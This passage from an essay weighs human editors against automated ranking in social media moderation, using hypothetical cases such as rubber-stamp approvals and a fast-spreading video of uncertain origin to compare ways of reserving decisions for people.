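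Human review also harms reviewers by exposing them to horrific material. The Electronic Frontier Foundation considers sparing them this exposure the main benefit of automated moderation. Griffin and Stallman deny that human review respects users' dignity when a badly paid worker on the other side of the world glances at their post. They would prefer a smaller workforce with better training and pay.

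This objection applies mostly to suppression. An editor choosing which local stories to recommend doesn't look at abuse all day, so her work needn't be much worse than a newspaper editor's. A service could reserve some decisions about what to promote for people without asking them to sort through its most violent videos.

The danger of concentrated power is a harder objection to answer. An editor with authority over individual posts can silence one critic of the local council, which is hard to do by changing how much weight a ranking system gives to replies, even though that change affects millions of posts. If a law requires an editor's approval, the state also has to define who counts as an editor, so officials know whom to pressure. Under China's rules, staff intervention already serves the state. *Social Media as the New Gatekeepers* criticises American progressives for wanting platforms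 to moderate more under the guidance of experts and political leaders. Douek, in *Verified Accountability*, warns that extensive government intervention can be a poor way to make platforms accountable for decisions about speech.

Supporters of human editors usually reply that power over feeds is already concentrated and that automation hides it. If the report about Twitter is right, Musk had his posts promoted without needing an editor. A service could also divide the authority among many editors, protect them from its owners and publish their decisions.

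Independence may help executives too. Klonick once suggested that Meta's Oversight Board could be a "convenient scapegoat" for controversial decisions. *Actually Existing Platform Self-Constraint Up to a Point* points out that a scapegoat might help executives stick to their own rules, because they don't take the political blame for unpopular decisions. A scapegoat might also protect them from criticism they deserve.

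None of these safeguards gives the editors a right to govern. Lazar says the Oversight Board's decisions often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but its power comes from Facebook's choice to create it. He thinks such authority has to come from the people subject to it, through democratic procedures. An editor appointed by the same company has no better claim to that authority. Yet democratic control of what people read could easily become the state control that Douek fears, and Lazar's general framework leaves open how to prevent that.

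### Two identical feeds

Suppose two services in the brown-water town show the same 35 posts in the same order every day for a year, but an editor chooses the posts on one and a model chooses them on the other. Readers of both learn the same news, get equally angry and are equally likely to stop drinking the water. If only outcomes mattered, neither service would be better than the other. The seriousness of a feed's effects can't by itself be a reason to prefer human editors, because both services have the same effects.

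How each service makes its choices still matters, because both may face new situations next year. The council might ask them to bury the story, or somebody might post convincing photographs from a different town. Even after a year of identical feeds, we can't be sure that the editor and the model would respond alike. The editor's response wouldn't necessarily be better. She might notice that the photographs show the wrong church, but she might also give in to the council because her sister works there.

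The two services also answer complaints differently. If the woman asks why her post was ranked thirtieth, the editor can say that a newer post seemed to cover the same problem, and the woman can reply that the newer post named the wrong street. An engineer at the automated service can show her the post's score and the rule that produced it, but this may not help much if she thinks the rule overlooks what matters.

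But if the editor works anonymously and never replies, the woman is worse off than she would be with an engineer who investigates and corrects the rule. A responsible person is valuable because they can explain a decision and change it. An editor who made the decision herself can explain it more easily, but she may still be unwilling to.

### A thousand approvals an hour

Suppose a model selects the posts, and an editor approves 1,000 of them an hour without reading any. She has 3.6 seconds for each, just enough to click. Readers get the same feed the model would have produced alone, but every post has a named person's approval.

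A human signature doesn't by itself make a feed better than an automated one. An editor who approves posts without reading them can't give a reason for any of her choices. She can be held responsible for approving posts she hadn't read, as long as she was free to refuse. If her manager set a quota of posts she had to approve, the manager should answer for it. Blaming the editor would put her in what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where a person is blamed for the failures of a system she had little control over.

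A feed that falsely appears to involve human editors may be worse than an openly automated one. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) distinguish actual human involvement in a decision from the appearance of it. They call the false appearance "skeuomorphic humanity", after design features that imitate an older object. It can leave people without a meaningful chance to contest a decision, because they misunderstand how it was made. It also makes it harder for the public to debate whether to accept automation at all. The paper cites European data-protection guidance that requires human oversight to be more than "a token gesture" and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

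Suppose instead that the editor spends Monday reading 1,000 of the model's choices, finds 12 bad ones and has the instructions corrected. She then approves everything for the rest of the week without reading it. She can now give some reason to trust the feed, but that reason comes from Monday's review, so she could stop approving items on Tuesday without losing anything.

### Reserving only some decisions

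Most proposals reserve a limited set of decisions for people, and which decisions those should be depends on the role people are meant to play. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list several roles a person might play in an automated system, and argue that policymakers should regulate people and software together instead of carelessly adding a person. Griffin and Stallman quote six of the roles: correcting errors, justifying decisions, protecting dignity, bearing responsibility, dealing with users and preserving jobs. For moderation, they think the important ones are correcting errors and making decisions understandable to users. They consider preserving jobs "a very bad reason" to involve people, given moderators' working conditions.

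| What people decide | Example | What software still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Certain subjects | Posts about an election or a pandemic | Other subjects, and usually which posts belong to the reserved ones |
| Severe penalties | Closing an account | Hiding or demoting a single post |
| Posts with wide reach | Anything about to pass 10,000 views | Posts with smaller audiences |
| Objectives and rules | Weights, thresholds and policies | What happens to each post |
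| Each user's own feed | Which ranker or filter to use | The order of posts under that choice |

Griffin and Stallman support parts of the first, second and fourth of these. They want expert staff to concentrate on currently sensitive subjects. They also want anyone who loses an account to be able to talk to a person, perhaps with exceptions for spam and duplicate accounts. For most other decisions, they would have policy experts study representative samples and use the findings to improve the software. Douek's argument also supports human control of the rules.

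The best-known proposal based on reach is the "circuit breaker", which pauses the spread of a fast-moving post while somebody checks it. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, recommended it in 2020. That year, Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed giving the choice to users through "middleware", software from outside companies that would rank or filter a platform's posts for them.

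### One video of uncertain origin

A two-day-old account posts a 40-second video that seems to show a man emptying a barrel into a town's reservoir, with his van's number plate in view. He may be poisoning the water, or he may be a contractor treating it. The video may also have been filmed in another country or generated by AI. At six in the evening it has 1,000 views, and the number is doubling every ten minutes. At that rate, it will reach 10,000 at about 6:33 and 64,000 at seven.

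Hiding the video may lead people to drink poisoned water if it's real, and promoting it may send a crowd to the van owner's house if it's false. The GDELT Project's *Why We Still Need Human Moderators In An AI-Powered World* describes both kinds of failure. Twitter left a violent image up for hours because it relied too much on people, and Facebook wrongly removed an image because it relied too much on algorithms.

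A service can reserve decisions by subject. If it reserves public emergencies for people, an editor should get the video. But nobody has declared an emergency at six o'clock, so software has to recognise one from footage of a man, a barrel and some water. If it files the video under "vehicles", the editor never sees it. A special rule for a crisis can also go wrong when people apply it without judgment. Pluralistic's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022) includes in its list of moderation failures a ban on mask advertisements that blocked volunteers who were making masks.

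A rule based on severity would require a person to hear an appeal if the service closed the account. That could protect a frightened witness who had joined only to post the video, unless the service treated the new account as spam. But the rule measures severity by what happens to the person who posted, so it would leave the video's reach to software, even though the residents and the van owner have more at stake than she does.

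If the service chooses videos for review by reach, this one triggers a review at 6:33, whatever its subject. If an editor takes an hour and the service keeps recommending the video, it will have 640,000 views when she decides, so the review is of little use unless the service pauses recommendations. She can then telephone the water company, compare the reservoir with older photographs and look for earlier copies of the video. She may still not know the answer after an hour, and the pause will have suppressed what might be a genuine warning for that long. The service would also have to add up the views of separate copies, or 100 accounts could each post one and stay below the limit.

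This seems the best of the five for a video like this, because it brings in a person when the stakes rise, even if no one foresaw the subject. It doesn't help with a threat that only 200 people see, even if one of them acts on it.

The service could instead have a rule, written months earlier, that software doesn't recommend unverified videos of apparent attacks to people who don't follow the account but leaves them visible to those who do. The rule would take effect within seconds, and whoever wrote it could defend it in public. But applying the rule wouldn't establish whether the man works for the water company. If he really is poisoning the reservoir, the rule delays the warning until somebody verifies the video, and it doesn't assign anyone to do that. A better rule would specify who has to check and what happens if that person can't decide.

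The rule should also require the service to save a copy for the police if it hides the video. The Electronic Frontier Foundation quotes Human Rights Watch's warning that removals may be destroying evidence of serious crimes without anyone knowing.

Users could decide for themselves. One resident might choose a feed that shows only what the town's newspaper has confirmed, while her neighbour chooses one that shows everything. Each gets what they asked for, and no single editor controls what the town sees. But the newspaper's editor now decides what the first resident sees, and she may hear about the poison too late. Her neighbour may act on an unconfirmed post and set off for the van owner's house at seven, though the van owner had no say in which feed his neighbours chose.
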